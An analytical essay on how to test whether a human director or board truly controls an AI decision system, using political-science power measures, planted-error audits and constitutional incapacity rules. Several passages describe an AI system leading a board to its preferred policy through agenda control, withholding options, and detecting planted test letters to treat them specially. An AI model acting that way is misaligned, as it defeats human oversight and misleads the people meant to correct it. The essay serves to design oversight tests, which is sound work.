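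Critics of the US Congress made an inference like Crowe's when they concluded, from how few hearings it held on regulatory agencies, that it did not control them. Weingast and Moran replied in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) that effective control would also produce few hearings, since an agency that fears punishment seldom needs it. To separate the two explanations, they examined whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending, and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher.

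Then the overseers changed. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its average rating fell from 57 that year to 26 in 1979. The FTC had too many proceedings under way to adjust at once. Congress's power over the agency became visible when the agency stopped matching its overseers' wishes and Congress responded with hearings and sanctions. The full Senate's average rating had barely moved for a decade before 1977, which counts somewhat against the explanation that senators and regulators were both following the public mood. An investigator at the benefits agency could look for a similar change in the letters after a new director with different views arrived.

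The rule protects the director only where she would notice a bad decision. Grey worried about a public that would certainly hear of a war. If the director signs everything, correctly predicting what she will sign puts no limit on the AI system. Her override rate may also be zero because she is anticipating the system's response, and no longer returns letters because she expects the same refusals to come back.

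People may also leave a veto unused out of complacency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, warns that people who oversee a system that is usually right tend to stop genuinely checking it. If independent checks keep finding errors in letters the director approved, Friedrich's rule is a poor explanation for her unused veto, because a system that anticipated her wishes would not keep making mistakes she would want corrected.

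### How much a sign is worth

The value of a warning sign depends on how much more often it appears under a facade than under real authority. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agency is a facade, which is odds of 1 to 9. A sign that is twice as likely under a facade doubles those odds to 2 to 9.

| Independent signs observed | Odds of a facade | Probability |
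|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |

This works only if the signs are independent. A backlog could shorten reviews, lower the override rate and leave the director no time for unscheduled questions. If the three signs always appear together for that reason, they count as one, and the probability stays at 18 per cent.

The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of agencies are facades, and each of the ten signs appears in 60 per cent of facades and 30 per cent of honest agencies, independently of the others. An investigator who found three signs and ignored the seven that were absent would put the probability of a facade at 47 per cent. Counting all ten lowers it to below 2 per cent, because a facade would show six signs on average and an honest agency three.

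Nobody has measured these ratios, and they surely differ from sign to sign. A falling override rate may be almost as common under real authority as under a facade, for the reasons Friedrich gave. Instructions that repeatedly change nothing are probably much stronger evidence of a facade. If they were five times as likely under a facade, observing them would by itself raise the probability of one from 10 to 36 per cent. The true ratios can't be calculated from historical cases, because the only facades on record are those that were discovered.

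Even an 18 per cent chance that the director is a figurehead can be enough to justify asking for the records in the first table, since the request takes some staff time and does little harm to a director who is in charge. At 47 per cent, a legislature that removed the director for being a figurehead would still be wrong more often than right, and it would not know whether the system or its operators had been making the decisions. To settle either question, the legislature needs evidence of what happens when the director wants a different outcome.

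## Tests that show who decides

When a director and her AI system would choose the same outcome, that outcome doesn't show which of them is in charge. The political scientist Robert Dahl built a method on this point during a dispute about who ran American cities. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) complained that theories of hidden rulers can take a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If the mayor turns out not to rule, a believer can say that the bankers behind the mayor do, and if the bankers don't either, that somebody behind the bankers does. Dahl proposed finding specific decisions on which the supposed rulers disagreed with other people, and checking whether the supposed rulers regularly got their way.

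Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, who had written well-known books about American elites, had not seriously tried this. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who quotes the remark, thinks Dahl used a complaint about method to avoid the substance of their work. Even if Domhoff is right, anyone who suspects a facade needs the discipline Dahl asked for. An investigator who finds that the AI system isn't in control can always suspect its operators next, and then the supplier's owners, and never accept that the director decides. The investigator should therefore state in advance what result would show that the director does.

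### Recording her view first

An outsider can apply Dahl's method at the imaginary benefits agency by drawing a random sample of claims and giving the director the evidence without the AI system's recommendation. She writes down what she would decide, then sees the recommendation and decides in the usual way. The outsider compares her first view with the claim's final outcome. These are invented results for 200 claims.

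| | Claims | Outcome matches her first view | Outcome matches the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the system agree at first | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| They disagree at first | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 200 | 173 | 197 |

The director and the system disagreed on 30 of the 200 claims, and she prevailed in 3 of them. The agency could still truthfully announce that outcomes match her independent judgement 86.5 per cent of the time, because 170 of the 173 matches are claims on which she and the system agreed.

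Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010), in *A model of influence in a social network*, measure one party's influence on another as the share of situations in which, having leaned different ways, the second party ends up deciding as the first wanted. By this measure, the system's influence on the director is 27 out of 30, or 0.9. They also point out that when someone changes sides after two other people both disagreed with her, an observer may be unable to tell which of them was responsible. The director may have given way to her deputy, who happened to agree with the system. Their stricter version counts only situations in which everybody else leaned against the party whose influence is being measured. To apply it, the agency would have the deputy record a view too, and count only the claims on which the system alone disagreed with the director.

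An influence of 0.9 doesn't prove that the director has lost her authority. The system's recommendation may have reflected a scan that she overlooked, in which case she was right to change her mind. To check, independent caseworkers could decide the 30 disputed claims from scratch. She was taking good advice if they agree with the system in 26 of them, but if they agree with her original decision in 15, she has been giving up sound judgements.

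The method has practical problems too. The director must form her first view from the original file, because the system's summary would influence it. At twenty minutes a claim, 200 claims would take her about 67 hours, so the outsider would have to spread them over several months. Writing down a view may also make her harder to sway. Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If the habit works, the test makes the director more independent while measuring her independence, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

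When a director disagrees with the system too rarely to provide 30 cases, an investigator can create a disagreement. The director picks a harmless change that the system would not make on its own, such as sending doctors a second reminder before refusing a claim for lack of records. The investigator randomly chooses which weeks' claims the change will apply to, and the director issues the instruction. Doctors can confirm whether the second reminders arrived, so nobody has to rely on the system's own report. If they arrive for claims from those weeks and not from others, the director can change at least this part of the agency's work.

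### Options that never reach the director

In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that Dahl had seen only one side of power. People can also use power to keep an issue from coming up, and then there is no disagreement to count. For example, the benefits system might never offer the option of paying a claimant while the agency waits for a missing record. The director would choose that option if she knew about it, but she doesn't, so her first view is "refuse." The system also recommends refusal, so the case would count as an agreement under Dahl's method.

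An independent party can look for options the system left out. Two experienced caseworkers from another agency take a sample of files and list every lawful option for each, without seeing the system's screen. The investigator compares their lists with the options the system showed and asks the director whether she would have taken any of the omitted ones. The important measure is the share of claims in which she would have, since leaving out options she would never have considered just saves her time.

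Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the study of ordinary decisions could meet all the demands of Bachrach and Baratz's idea. The test with the lists partly supports this, since it turns an omission into a question on which the director and the system can disagree. But somebody has to find the omitted option first, and a researcher who studied only the recorded decisions would have had no reason to look. Debnam also complained that the idea fails to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The agency faces this difficulty too. An engineer may have removed the option of interim payment, or the system may have learned to leave it out from old files in which caseworkers never used it. The list would look the same either way, and only the history of the system's instructions and training could help show which happened.

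Whoever controls a board's agenda can also lead it to a bad outcome without hiding anything. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies, w, x, y and z. In the version used here, an AI system proposes policies to a three-member board, which decides by majority, and z is the current policy.

| | Order of preference, best first |
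|---|---|
| AI system | w, x, y, z |
| Member A | z, w, x, y |
| Member B | x, y, z, w |
| Member C | y, z, w, x |

The system proposes replacing the existing policy, z, with y, and the board approves because B and C prefer y to z. The system then proposes x, which passes because A and B prefer it to y. Finally it proposes w, which passes because A and C prefer it to x. The board has now adopted the system's favourite policy, although all three members would rather have kept z.

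Ali and colleagues prove that foreseeing this outcome would not protect the board's members from it. If the board rejects y in the first of three rounds, the system can still bring it to x by the end. A and C prefer w to x, so they vote for y knowing that it leads to w. The result holds more generally if there are enough rounds and if, for every policy except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. It also depends on a deadline. Earlier work they discuss found that agenda setters have much less power when a board can reopen a question indefinitely.

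A single director with stable preferences is safe from this trick because she would approve only changes she considered improvements. For a board, the investigator should have members rank all the options, including the existing policy, before they see any proposal. The investigator could then check whether members had ranked the final policy below the original, which no single vote would reveal.

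### Planting known errors

Independent caseworkers can disagree about the right answer to a difficult claim, but an investigator who plants an error knows in advance that the letter is wrong. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester in its experiment on permission requests, while airports have planted errors routinely for years.

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether to search them. They almost never see a real bomb, so they get little practice and no feedback on what they miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how many airports address this with software that projects a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. The officers see more threats than they otherwise would, and managers use their responses to measure performance. *Using Threat Image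 Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message appears when an officer finds the projected image, misses it, or reports a threat when the software had projected none. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* contains fictional images approved for use on the country's aviation screening equipment.

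To do the same at the benefits agency, an outsider could take a closed claim with a known answer, change the identifying details, introduce a mistake and slip the resulting letter in among the day's 3,000. Some mistakes should be visible in the letter itself, such as a wrong date, and others only to someone who opens the file, such as a summary that omits a report supporting the claimant. The hardest mistake to catch would be the AI agents' failure to request a record, which the director can notice only if she knows the record ought to exist. Neither she nor the operators should know which letters the outsider planted, and the outsider must intercept any that she approves.

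If she catches none of 30 planted errors, the investigator can say with 95 per cent confidence that her true catch rate is below about 9.5 per cent. This assumes that she catches or misses each error independently of the others. With a catch rate of p, her chance of missing all 30 is then (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.095. If her rate were higher than that, she would miss all 30 less than one time in twenty. By the same calculation, if she catches all 30, the investigator can say with the same confidence that her true rate is above about 90.5 per cent.

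Results in the middle are less precise. If she catches 15 of the 30, the 95 per cent range runs from about 31 to 69 per cent, which is too wide to show whether she has improved since last year. Airports have a similar problem. Hofer and Schwaninger examined when managers could use the data to judge individual officers, and strongly recommended aggregating it. The director's results also apply only to the kinds of error the outsider planted, so she may catch thirty wrong dates and still miss every absent specialist.

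Planted errors must therefore resemble real ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposed checking this for airport images by comparing screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. A benefits agency could take its planted errors from appeals that claimants had won, so that they would at least be mistakes its system had once made.

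The number of planted errors also affects the result. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. An outsider who filled half of a test batch with errors would make the director more vigilant than on ordinary days. Planting thirty letters in a month of 60,000 would have very little effect on the director's vigilance. The outsider should also hold back the results until the end, because immediate feedback would alert the director that a test was under way, even though such feedback may help to train airport officers.

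Real authority requires the power to correct errors as well as notice them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in their human oversight framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry the action out. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. For each planted error that the director sends back, the investigator should check what the AI agents do next. If they return the same refusal with better reasons and she signs it, she has detected the error without being able to correct it.

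### Telling inability from reluctance

Seeded errors make it possible to measure the reviewer's attention separately from the system's accuracy, which the override rate does not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong, and two reviewers each send back 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, but one reads the letters and catches 40 of the errors, while the other picks letters at random.

| | Reads the letters | Picks at random (average) |
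|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters sent back (hits) | 40 | 2.5 |
| Wrong letters approved (misses) | 10 | 47.5 |
| Correct letters sent back (false alarms) | 10 | 47.5 |
| Correct letters approved | 940 | 902.5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 5% |

The four kinds of outcome come from signal detection theory, which *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies to airport screening. The theory separates a person's ability to tell whether a signal is present from their willingness to report one. A common measure of this ability is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewer who reads has a d′ of 0.84 − (−2.31), or 3.15. For the one who picks at random, both rates are 5 per cent,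 so d′ is zero.

A director's willingness to reject letters can change while her ability to spot errors stays the same. With a d′ of 2, she might catch 50 per cent of errors and wrongly send back 2.3 per cent of correct letters. If she becomes more reluctant to reject anything, she might catch only 16 per cent and wrongly send back 0.1 per cent, with the same d′. Something like this happens when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that hits and false alarms both fell and that people were quicker to answer that nothing was there. But people also looked at fewer objects in each image, so reluctance was not the whole explanation.

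The distinction matters for the director because the remedies differ. If her d′ is close to zero for medical claims, she cannot tell good refusals from bad ones, so she is functionally incapacitated for that class and encouraging her to speak up will not help. If her d′ is high but she catches few errors, she can recognise them but lets most of them pass, perhaps because rejecting a letter means writing a new one. The agency could fix that by letting her send a claim to a caseworker with one click. To estimate d′, the investigator needs her false alarm rate as well as her hit rate, which requires a sample of letters that independent caseworkers have confirmed as correct.

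### When the office-holder is a board

A board can lose its authority even if some of its members think for themselves. Moon and Boudreaux model this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into decisions. On a three-member board that decides by majority, any two members form a coalition that can decide the outcome. On the model's three measures, this board has three minimal coalitions, each has two members, and all of those members are human.

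In their model, AI can change this through three pathways. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions, as when an agency abolishes two of the three seats. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power. The third pathway is agenda control by AI systems, which Boudreaux told RAND is the subtlest because people would not know about the options they had lost.

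If members A and B always vote as the AI system recommends, the system gets its majority whatever C does. The board still has three minimal decisive coalitions by law, but in practice the only one is the system alone. This is a small-scale version of the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model. A human autocrat who decided everything would also be the only minimal decisive coalition, so the investigator has to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how small it is.

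Boudreaux gives three reasons why a society might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. A small board is in a better position, at least at first. A and B can stop following the system at the next meeting if they still know how to judge a claim. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and the board could test this by deciding one month's cases without the system.

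RAND's researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Existing evaluations of new models cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not effects on decision-making. The idea is sensible, but an audit of the model alone could not establish who controls a particular board, because boards advised by the same model might differ in whether they ever challenge it. An audit would also have to measure how closely the board's members follow the model's advice.

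Cornelis Hoede and Reinier Bakker proposed such a measure in 1982. Most indices of voting power start from the votes that people cast. Hoede and Bakker started from each person's inclination, meaning what that person would have chosen without anyone's influence, which may differ from the vote. Rusinowska and de Swart (2007), in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, explain it as the proportion of times the group's decision matches a person's inclination, minus the proportion of times it does not. The calculation treats every combination of yes and no inclinations as equally likely. In symbols, the index of person k is

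HB(k) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum of gd(B*i*) over every combination *i* in which k leans towards yes.

Here n is the number of people or systems with inclinations, B turns inclinations into votes, and gd is +1 if the group then decides yes and −1 if it decides no. An index of 1 means the group always does what k wants. An index of 0 means k gets the preferred result half the time, as often as someone with no influence would.

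Rusinowska and de Swart illustrate this with a family in which a proposal passes only if both parents vote for it. The child's vote doesn't count, and the father always votes as the mother wishes. The mother's index is 1, and the father and child each have 0. Someone who saw only the rules would think the parents were equals, but Rusinowska and de Swart call the mother a kind of hidden dictator.

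The next table applies the index to the board, where the AI system has an inclination but no vote.

| Members who always follow the system | System's index | Each follower's index | Each independent member's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | – |

If one member follows the system, it has as much power as a full member. If both A and B follow it, it has all the power, and C's index drops from 0.5 to 0 even though C's behaviour has not changed. C would do very well in an interview, but the interview would reveal nothing about who controls the board. Even if A and B each follow the system in only a random 80 per cent of cases and otherwise vote as they like, the system's average index is 0.8 and C's is 0.18.

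Enlarging the board helps a little. If two independent members join A, B and C, and A and B still follow the system every time, the system's index falls to 0.75 and the three independent members have 0.25 each. Rusinowska and de Swart get the same figures for a committee with one leader, one follower and three independents. They call this a paradox of new members because a member who had no power gains some when the committee grows.

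The index treats every combination of inclinations as equally likely, but board members who have read the same file will often agree. Grabisch and Rusinowska also object that the index does not show who influences whom. In their example, a family of two parents and a child decides by majority, and the child follows the parents whenever they agree, yet all three have an index of 0.5. Recorded first views would supply the missing information. If A gives way in all 30 recorded disagreements with the system, the calculation used for seeded errors gives 95 per cent confidence that A holds out in fewer than 9.5 per cent of such cases.

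### Tests that nobody can rehearse

Wilson's inner circle got him through the senators' visit by choosing the hour, preparing him for the subject and staying in the room. To prevent this, a test of a modern office-holder should let an outsider choose the time and the cases, keep the inner circle away, and include questions that require judgement nobody could have supplied beforehand.

An inspector might arrive at the benefits agency without notice, randomly pick ten claims refused the previous day, and sit down with the director without her deputy, the supplier's staff or her AI assistant. She may consult the files and the statute, and if she needs a helper because of a disability, the inspector brings one. The inspector should ask why the agency's rules led to each refusal and what would have changed it. The inspector should not test whether she remembers the claims, because a director who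 delegates openly has no reason to. The inspector then changes a fact in a claim, for example by adding a specialist's letter that contradicts the agency's doctor, and asks her to decide it again.

If the official delegates ordinary claims, the inspector can instead test how well she knows the rules. Shortly before the visit, the inspector invents a study finding that a standard test for nerve damage misses a third of patients. The inspector then asks the official which rule she would change in response, and how she would find out whether the AI agents had applied the change. One poor answer could mean only that she slept badly, so a legislature should wait for several such visits before drawing a conclusion.

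A director who expects inspections will prepare for them. Preparing by reading more files does no harm, since it makes her better at the job. It is a problem if she only learns the test, as an airport officer might learn to recognise a familiar fictional gun without getting better at finding real ones. Using new cases reduces this risk. The investigator can also compare inspection weeks with ordinary weeks. If the director spends two minutes on each sampled letter during inspection weeks and six seconds in ordinary weeks, the inspection has measured what she is capable of, which is more than the agency's claimants normally get.

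The AI system may detect the test too. A missing tax history or an odd reference number could give away a planted claimant, and the system might then flag the letter to the director or handle it with unusual care. Operators with something to hide could configure it to do so. The director's catch rate would then be high, but it would depend entirely on the system she was supposed to be checking. The outsider can make this harder by inserting the error after the system has finished with the letter and before the director sees it, provided that the operators do not also control her screen.

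Independent caseworkers can re-decide a random sample of real claims after the letters have gone out, which removes the need for planted cases. Until someone draws the sample, nothing distinguishes those claims from the rest, so neither the director nor the system can treat them differently. This method costs more than planting cases, produces some disputes about the right answer, and finds mistakes only after they have affected real claimants.

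### Agreement that the system has produced

After three years of reading the system's reasons, the director may have adopted its reasoning. Her first views already match its recommendations, and she finds nothing she would have preferred in the independent caseworkers' lists. Her agreement is sincere, so Dahl's method has no conflict to count. If the system's reasons have persuaded her that a bad ground for refusal is a good one, she will not treat refusals on that ground as errors.

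The same figures could mean that the system has learned to anticipate the director's wishes, which would leave her in charge. To find out which of them has changed, the agency could have her decide 100 old claims before the system arrives, seal her answers, and later compare them with what she and the system decide on the same claims. If she approved 60 at first but now approves 45, and the system approves 44, her judgement has moved towards the system's. If she still approves 60 and the system has gone from 44 to 59, the system has moved towards hers.

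Even then, the investigator would not know whether the system had misled her or taught her something. Medical knowledge and the law also change in three years. Experienced people who have never used the system could decide the same 100 claims. If they also pay about 45 instead of 60, the system is probably not the cause. If they still pay 60, she should have to explain the difference with evidence that did not come through the system. An agency that installs its system without first sealing a set of decisions cannot make this comparison later.

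## Rules for declaring a decision-maker incapable

Suppose an outsider has tested the director of the imaginary benefits agency and found that she catches almost none of the errors in medical claims. Someone then needs the legal power to act on the finding. Constitutions have long included rules for leaders who cannot do their jobs. These rules differ in who may start the process, what evidence is needed, who takes over, and how the leader can object or return.

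| Rule | Who starts it | Evidence | Who takes over | How the leader contests or returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Twenty-Fifth Amendment, Section 3 | The president | The president's own letter | Vice-president | A second letter |
| US Twenty-Fifth Amendment, Section 4 | Vice-president and a majority of department heads | None specified | Vice-president | A letter denying the inability, after which Congress may have to decide |
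| UK Regency Act 1937 | Any three of five named people | Must include physicians' evidence in cases of illness | A regent | A new declaration by the same kind of group |
| French constitution, Article 7 | The government, which asks the Constitutional Council to rule | None specified | President of the Senate | If the Council finds the incapacity permanent, the country elects a new president |
| Nigerian constitution, section 144 | Two-thirds of the cabinet | Confirmation by five doctors | Vice-president, under section 146 | No return, because the president loses the office |
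| Nigerian constitution, section 145 (before amendment) | The president | The president's own letter | Vice-president | A second letter |

### Who can start the process, and who can block it

Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment is for presidents who know they will be unable to do their job. It had been used three times by 2018, in 1985, 2002 and 2007 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Murrill explains in *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* that presidents handed over power while sedated for medical procedures such as colonoscopies.

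Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers a president who cannot or will not declare their own inability, and nobody has ever invoked it. According to Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), the vice-president and at least eight of the 15 department heads write to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice-president takes over as soon as they send the letter. The president can reply that no inability exists. The vice-president and department heads then have four days to repeat their claim, and if they do, Congress has 21 days to decide. The president regains power unless two-thirds of those present in each house side with the vice-president. The president also regains power if Congress lets the deadline pass without voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

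With all 100 senators present, 34 could restore a president whom the rest of the government considered incapable. Impeachment needs a two-thirds vote only in the Senate, so keeping a protesting president from power under Section 4 is harder than removing one for good. Supporters of the amendment wanted such safeguards and insisted, according to the Federation of American Scientists, that it was "not intended to facilitate the removal of an unpopular or failed President".

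The amendment does not define "unable". Just Security argues that the word could cover a president who still manages some public appearances but cannot make the central decisions behind the scenes, which fairly describes Wilson in December 1919. The word could also cover a kidnapped president. That case is the closest these rules come to functional incapacity, since a kidnapped president may be healthy but unable to learn what is happening or give an order that anyone carries out.

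The *Regency Act 1937* (1937) has a similar ground, for a sovereign who is "for some definite cause not available". Any three of five people can declare the sovereign incapable or unavailable: the sovereign's spouse, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons and two senior judges. Only the Lord Chancellor is a minister, so the government cannot block a declaration that the others support. The bill's original list included the next in line to the throne, who would normally become regent. Auckland Star's *Amendment Made in New Regency Bill* (1937) reports that the Home Secretary removed the heir after the bill aroused suspicion in Parliament. Britain could safely make the procedure easy partly because a regent gains so little real power.

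In France, the Constitutional Council decides whether the president is incapacitated, by an absolute majority of its members. Presidents choose only three of its nine appointed members, so it is more independent than a cabinet. But only the government can ask it to rule on incapacity, and no French government has ever done so, even in 1974, when President Georges Pompidou was dying in office. Article 7 of the constitution also limits what the president of the Senate gains by standing in, since a caretaker may not call a referendum or dissolve the National Assembly.

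### Yar'Adua's missing letter

On 23 November 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua of Nigeria flew to Saudi Arabia for treatment of a heart condition without sending parliament a letter to say he was going. Under section 145 of the constitution, that letter would have made his deputy, Goodluck Jonathan, acting president. Nigerian Law Guru's *Averting a Looming Constitutional Crisis in Nigeria* (2024) explains that a vice-president gains the power automatically once the letter arrives, without the president's permission, but that any attempt to exercise all the president's functions before then is void. Section 145 therefore could not transfer power if the president was too ill to write the letter.

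There was also a political reason for delay. The ruling party alternated the presidency between north and south, and according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, Yar'Adua's northern backers wanted to keep his southern deputy out of office.

Yar'Adua gave his only broadcast interview to the BBC's Hausa service on 12 January, seven weeks after he left Nigeria. The next day a judge allowed Jonathan to use executive powers as vice-president but would not make him acting president without a formal transfer, according to JURIST's *Nigeria court rules VP may take executive powers in president’s absence* (2010).

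Section 144 offered another way. On 22 January a court gave the cabinet 14 days to resolve whether Yar'Adua was capable of governing, and JURIST's *Nigeria court orders cabinet to pass resolution on president's ability to govern* (2010) reported that ministers would hear from five doctors. On 27 January the ministers announced that he was "not incapable", while the Senate passed a resolution asking him for the letter. Two days later, a court rejected a lawsuit by the Nigerian Bar Association and ruled that he did not have to transfer power, as JURIST's *Nigeria court rules president not required to transfer power to VP* (2010) reported. The justice minister, Michael Aondoakaa, said the question was now "settled".

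It lasted eleven more days, until both houses of parliament passed motions on 9 February handing Jonathan the president's functions. Stearns (2010), in *Nigerian Lawmakers Name Acting President*, noted that Yar'Adua had still not written to parliament. David Mark, the leader of the Senate, reasoned that the BBC interview had effectively served as notice. Brookings (2016) calls this ingenious, and says that senior legislators relied on a "doctrine of necessity" that nobody had invoked in Nigeria before. The appointment followed neither of the constitution's two procedures. One of Jonathan's first acts was to remove Aondoakaa from the justice ministry.

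Yar'Adua returned to Nigeria on 24 February but did not appear in public, and Jonathan continued as acting president. Yar'Adua died on 5 May.

Jonathan has since given a different account of the letter. TheCable's *Jonathan*, a Nigerian news report, quotes him as saying that Yar'Adua signed one but an aide never delivered it. This account suits Jonathan, because it makes his rise look like Yar'Adua's own wish. If it is true, requiring a letter from the leader allowed whoever was carrying it to block the handover of power.

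A later amendment to section 145 gave the president 21 days to send the letter. If none arrives, a simple majority in each house can make the vice-president acting president. Under that rule, parliament could have acted on 14 December 2009, eight weeks earlier than it did. An inner circle that wants to prevent the transfer of power now has to produce a document that investigators can later examine.

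### Bourguiba's doctors

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence in 1956 and was president for life. By November 1987 he was 84, frail and increasingly erratic. Under Tunisia's constitution, the prime minister would become president if the president became permanently incapable. The prime minister was Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, a general Bourguiba had appointed the month before. During the night of 6 November, seven doctors signed a certificate that Bourguiba could no longer do his job. By most accounts they did not examine him first. The next morning, Ben Ali announced on the radio that he had taken over.

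Bourguiba lived in confinement in his home town until his death in 2000. Ben Ali ruled until an uprising drove him out in 2011.

The doctors may well have been right about Bourguiba's health, and many Tunisians welcomed the change. The procedure was still a seizure of power, because the man who obtained the certificate gained from it and Bourguiba had no chance to contest it.

Under Nigeria's rule, an absent president stayed in office for eleven weeks, while a general used Tunisia's to become president overnight. Making such a rule easier to invoke reduces the danger that an unfit leader stays on, but it also makes the rule more useful to a usurper. Excluding the person who would take power from the decision protects against usurpers without making it much harder to remove an unfit leader. The British Home Secretary did this when he took the heir off the list of people who could declare the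 monarch incapable.

### Why a leader's appointees rarely act

Ministers who declare their leader incapable are acting against the person who appointed them. Betsy DeVos, the US education secretary, reportedly supported using Section 4 of the 25th Amendment after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. She is the only department head Just Security identifies as having done so. In Nigeria, a court ordered ministers to consider whether President Yar'Adua was incapable, and they found him "not incapable". Two weeks later, after parliament had acted, the same cabinet confirmed Jonathan as acting president.

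A minister who speaks first may lose the job, as Lansing did, while one who stays silent is safe. Requiring a majority makes a declaration even less likely. Suppose a president really is incapable, and the vice-president and the 15 department heads each have an independent 40 per cent chance of supporting a declaration. The chance that at least eight department heads support it is about 21 per cent, and the chance of getting both that majority and the vice-president is less than 9 per cent. In practice they would watch one another, so the true chance could be higher once a few had spoken, or close to zero if none wanted to be first.

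Staff can also work around a leader they doubt. Just Security cites reports that during the rescue of a downed pilot in Iran in April 2026, aides kept President Donald Trump out of the live discussions and updated him at intervals because they thought his reactions would not help. A workaround like this lets aides get through a crisis without declaring the president incapable, and gives them some control over what he knows.

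The Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets Congress replace the department heads with another body. A bill of April 2026 would set up a commission of 17 doctors and retired senior officials, none of them serving officials. Rep. Jamie Raskin's *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity* says Congress could also order the commission to examine the president. But the vice-president would still have to agree to any declaration, so in the example above, even a commission that always recognised a genuine incapacity would raise the chance of a declaration only to 40 per cent.

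Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026) reports that the bill has 50 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and Just Security expects such a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. In November, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) still said that a transfer of power required the support of the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet.

### Two unanswered calls

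An airliner has a second pilot who can take over in seconds. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the UN aviation agency's medical manual, describes how crews are trained to recognise "subtle" incapacitation, in which a pilot looks well and keeps working but performs badly, often without knowing it. Under the two-communication rule, which began at United Airlines, pilots should suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages, or to one if the flight has also deviated significantly from its standard procedure or flight path.

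The rule calls for "a high index of suspicion", which is weaker than a presumption that the pilot is incapacitated. Versions of the rule differ on what the other pilot should do next. Pope (1988), in *Order in the Cockpit*, says most flight managers added a sentence telling the other pilot to take command if safety was about to be compromised. Pope feared that a healthy captain might fight for the controls, and describes a softer version in which the other pilot only has to "be prepared" to take over.

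In 1984 the medical director of a major British airline reported on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations staged at critical phases of flight during routine simulator checks. About 500 coincided with another major failure. Of the other 800 or so, only one in 400 ended in a simulated crash, because the second pilot took control in the rest. However, the crews could anticipate trouble in a simulator. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 simulator study in which crews took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to detect a subtle incapacitation, averaging 1.5 minutes.

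Regulators use a more cautious figure than one in 400. They assume that only a tenth of a one-hour flight is critical and that one in 100 incapacitations during that time would cause a fatal accident. That gives one fatal accident per 1,000 incapacitations, so a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. Real events are too rare to check this estimate well. According to the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, medical events affected pilots on 47 US airline flights from 1993 to 1998 and led to two accidents, neither of them fatal.

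Training has worked less well for mental incapacitation. The manual highlights pilots who are disoriented or obstinate "while physically able and vocally responsive", and says that the captain is the most difficult case. In one of Pope's scenarios, a captain drifts off course and answers "Of course!" when his junior asks whether he is all right. The benefits director would answer just as confidently. The junior pilot can detect the problem by comparing where the aircraft is with where it should be, but only if both pilots know the plan.

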